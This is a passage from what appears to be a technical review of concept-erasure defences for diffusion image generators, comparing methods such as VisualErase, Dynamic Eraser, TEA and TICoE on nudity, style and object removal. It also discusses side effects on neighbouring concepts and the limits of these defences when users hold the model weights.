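$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}.$$

Suppose each latent is a single number, with *z*<sup>src</sup> = 2, *z*<sup>ref</sup> = 1, *α* = 0.8, *σ* = 0.6 and *ε* = 0.5. The noisy latent is 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9. An ordinary network should predict the true noise, 0.5, and removing that noise gives back 2. The new target is (1.9 − 0.8)/0.6 = 1.83, and removing that noise gives (1.9 − 1.1)/0.8 = 1, the latent of the edited picture.

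Training applies this target twice, once with the picture's own prompt and once with an empty prompt. Another loss keeps the network's predictions on the edited pictures close to those of the original model. The empty prompt mattered most. When the developers tried to recover Van Gogh's style from a picture without using any text, they succeeded 76% of the time with the original model, 66% after training with only the pictures' prompts, 2% after training with only the empty prompt, and never after training with both.

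The recovery rate also depended on which weights were trained. Training only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which UCE edits, left a recovery rate of 46%, while training only self-attention reduced it to zero. This agrees with the earlier comparison of ESD-x and ESD-u.

For nudity, the same test succeeded with 42% of pictures on the original model, 42% after UCE, 39% after ESD and none after VisualErase. VisualErase trains the network to turn noisy pictures of the concept into something else. As with gradient ascent, the result therefore shows that this training worked, but not that every trace of the concept is gone.

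For prompts that named or implied nudity, 36% of the original model's pictures were nude, compared with none when it used VisualErase. With VisualErase, the model added clothes in some pictures and produced a blur that looked like censorship in others. The paper has no separate results for prompts that only implied nudity.

### Correcting activations during generation

A safeguard that reads activations can respond to phrasings nobody listed, as the early detectors do, and can change the activations instead of blocking the request. *Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Gong, 2026) changes activations this way in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The method first averages the activations for prompts that contain the concept to get a point *C<sub>S</sub>*. It then finds harmless captions whose embeddings lie near the edge of the concept's region and combines their activations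 into a second point, *C<sub>N</sub>*, giving most weight to captions that resemble the current prompt.

While the model generates a picture, the program compares the activations in the middle of the U-Net with both points. If they are closer to *C<sub>S</sub>* than a threshold allows, it moves them along the line from *C<sub>S</sub>* to *C<sub>N</sub>*:

$$f'=f+a\,(C_N-C_S),\qquad a=\frac{(f-C_N)\cdot(C_S-C_N)}{(1+\lambda)\,\lVert C_S-C_N\rVert^2}.$$

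This value of *a* minimises the squared distance from *f'* to *C<sub>N</sub>* plus *λ* times the squared size of the change. If *C<sub>S</sub>* is 5, *C<sub>N</sub>* is 1, *f* is 4 and *λ* is 1, then *a* is 12/32 = 0.375 and *f'* is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, halfway between the old activation and the harmless point. A smaller *λ* moves the activation closer to the harmless point.

On sexual prompts selected from I2P, the share of flagged pictures fell from 69% to zero. For cats it fell from 95% to 2%, and for Van Gogh from 98% to zero. Violent content fell only from 85% to 36%. Perhaps a single average can't represent violence, as we would expect from Cai and colleagues' argument that broad concepts need many prototypes. ESD also scored zero on the sexual prompts, with Q16 used to flag pictures for both methods, so that result doesn't set the method apart.

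Gong's full method corrects both the text embeddings and the cross-attention activations, and Gong also tested each correction alone. Correcting only the embeddings left 9% of the sexual pictures, and correcting only the activations left 17%. For Van Gogh, correcting the activations worked better, leaving 4.5% compared with 12% for the embeddings. So much of the method's effect on nudity comes from the text, although it looks like a defence of internal features. Even the activations it corrects are in cross-attention, where the prompt influences the image. The method was not tested on a concept that came from an image. Such a test matters because a correction further inside the network could in principle act on that kind of concept, while prototypes and TEA could not.

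The method hardly changed ordinary pictures, because it acts only when the activations look unsafe. The CLIP score rose from 27.03 to 27.09, and FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, rose from 17.27 to 17.31 (lower is better). Gong also moves activations towards an average of real ones, which may be why the method did less damage than suppressing sparse features did.

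Farashah and colleagues found the same advantage when they compared methods for erasing celebrities. GLoCE adds a small module to the denoising network for each erased celebrity that acts only on image features that seem to belong to that person. With ten celebrities erased, a classifier still recognised them in 5.2% of GLoCE's pictures, but other celebrities looked almost as they had before. With TEA, the classifier recognised the erased celebrities in fewer than 1% of pictures, but its recognition rate for other people fell from 89.8% to 82.6%. GLoCE also made each picture take about 20% longer to generate, while TEA adds no time after a few seconds of training.

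Changes to the weights of the denoising network usually take longer to prepare. TICoE needed 52 minutes for one object, and VisualErase needed 14 minutes for one style on a more powerful processor. Once made, the changes add no time to each picture. A service that makes millions of pictures would therefore lose far less time to an hour of preparation than to a 20% delay on every picture.

### When users hold the weights

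A company that generates pictures on its own servers can use any of these defences, because its users have access only to the prompt and the result. People who download the model can remove a correction that runs during generation, because they control the program and the weights work without the correction. Pham and colleagues point out that users of open models can easily disable output filters. Gong makes a similar objection to filters, but it applies equally to Gong's own method and to the prototypes of Cai and colleagues.

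TEA changes weights, but only in the encoder, which is separate from the denoising network. This separation lets one modified encoder protect several generators, but it also makes the protection easy to remove. Anyone with a copy of the original encoder can put it back, and the unchanged denoising network will work with it as before.

Diversified Unlearning, TICoE and VisualErase give more protection here because they change the denoising network itself, leaving no separate part to remove. A user could still train the model further on pictures of the concept. The success of SAE-Audit suggests that relearning might be quick when most of the necessary layers still work, but that audit didn't retrain anything. Farashah and colleagues name relearning as an open problem for TEA.

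Even a perfect edit protects little if the original weights are already public, because anyone who wants the erased concept can download them. The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, on which most of these experiments ran, are public. The developer of an open model would have to erase the concept before the first release and keep the unedited version private. A defence built into the software can still help prevent accidental nudity, since most people who enter a harmless prompt have no reason to switch it off.

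### What else disappears

An erasure method can look successful because it has removed more than the concept. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Occurring Associated REtained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, found that erasing nudity can stop a model from drawing people at all. They call harmless things that often appear with an erased concept CARE concepts, and score methods on how well they preserve them. Their own method, ReCARE, collects words for such things from pictures of the erased concept and uses them during training to keep those things in place. (This is a different group from the one that separated male and female nudity.)

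Farashah and colleagues saw something similar with celebrities, where some older methods scored well partly because their pictures contained no face.

*Beyond Text Prompts* measured how much erasing an object damages the generation of things that resemble it or appear in similar settings. The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still recognised these things. Phones, cameras and umbrellas were tested after erasing guns, and whales and goldfish after erasing the tench. Co-Erasing is an earlier method that also combines text with images. The last column gives the CLIP score on ordinary captions after erasing guns.

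| | Phone | Camera | Umbrella | Whale | Goldfish | Ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98 | 93 | 96 | 98 | 98 | – |
| ESD | 80 | 68 | 93 | 76 | 76 | 0.302 |
| UCE | 94 | 87 | 94 | 76 | 60 | 0.312 |
| Co-Erasing | 53 | 40 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 0.304 |
| TICoE | 96 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0.304 |

Co-Erasing and TICoE have the same CLIP score on ordinary captions, yet the model drew recognisable cameras less than half as often after Co-Erasing as after TICoE. Ordinary captions seldom mention anything close to the erased object, so the usual test can miss a serious loss. The drawing test used few pictures, apparently around 60 per object, but a gap of 52 percentage points is far too large to be sampling error. TICoE's developers designed the drawing test themselves.

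Other standard measures can also miss damage. In the comparison published with *VisualErase*, erasing Van Gogh with MACE improved a model's FID from 14.0 to 12.4 but lowered its CLIP score from 26.6 to 23.5. The pictures looked realistic but matched their prompts less well, and a developer who checked only FID would conclude that the model had improved.

Using more phrases to erase a concept can do more damage to other concepts. When *Beyond Text Prompts* gave every method the same list of phrases for "gun", the success rate of adversarial prompts against UCE fell from 36% to 20%, but the share of recognisable objects in what seems to be the camera test also fell, from 87% to 40%. For ESD, the longer list brought no improvement against adversarial prompts, and the share of recognisable objects fell from 68% to 60%. In Pham and colleagues' results, by contrast, added contexts mostly protected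 other concepts. One possible reason is that their anchors repeat the context, so the training shows what should stay. A list that describes a gun in many settings, without matching anchors, may lead the program to erase parts of the settings too.

### Overlap between the concept and its neighbours

Some of this damage comes from crude training, but overlap sets a limit that better training can't remove. Suppose that a unit vector *v* represents the concept, another unit vector *u* represents a harmless neighbour, and *v* · *u* = 0.6. Removing *v* from the activations leaves the neighbour with

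$$u-0.6\,v,\qquad \lVert u-0.6\,v\rVert=\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8,$$

so it loses a fifth of its length. To leave *u* untouched, the defence could remove only the part of *v* at right angles to *u*, and then 0.6*u* of the concept would remain. This trade-off is the same whether the vectors are text embeddings, image vectors or activations. More phrases and better pictures can locate *v* more accurately, but they don't change the angle between *v* and *u*.

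However, the angle may differ from one part of the network to another, so where a defence acts still matters. TICoE removed guns in nearly every test and preserved cameras almost completely, which suggests that the overlap between some objects is small enough to work around. We would not expect this result if a model drew guns only by combining parts that it also needed for cameras. Nudity is a harder case because it shares skin, bodies and poses with many harmless pictures.

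A defence can also avoid the trade-off in most pictures by first checking whether the concept is present. But the check can be wrong, and a false alarm from a detector such as CSTI would needlessly change a harmless picture. Replacing the concept with something specific, as VisualErase does when it adds clothes, also helps because it specifies that the person, the pose and the room should stay, which an instruction to move away from nudity doesn't.

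Broad concepts are hard to block partly because it is hard to decide what belongs to them. Cai and colleagues identified the words closest to each of their prototypes. Of the 16 prototypes for sexual content, four matched explicit female nudity and three matched lingerie or swimwear. Others were closest to "sculpted", "wrestlers" and "hikers". Five of the 16 for illegal activity matched graffiti and murals. One prototype for shocking content was closest to "nollywood", "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth", although the similarities were low, at about 0.09. Steering pictures away from that prototype could unintentionally reduce how often the model draws Black people. Because each prototype is a separate vector with a list of nearby words, a developer can find this one and delete it before using the rest. The same association would be much harder to find in an edit spread over millions of weights.
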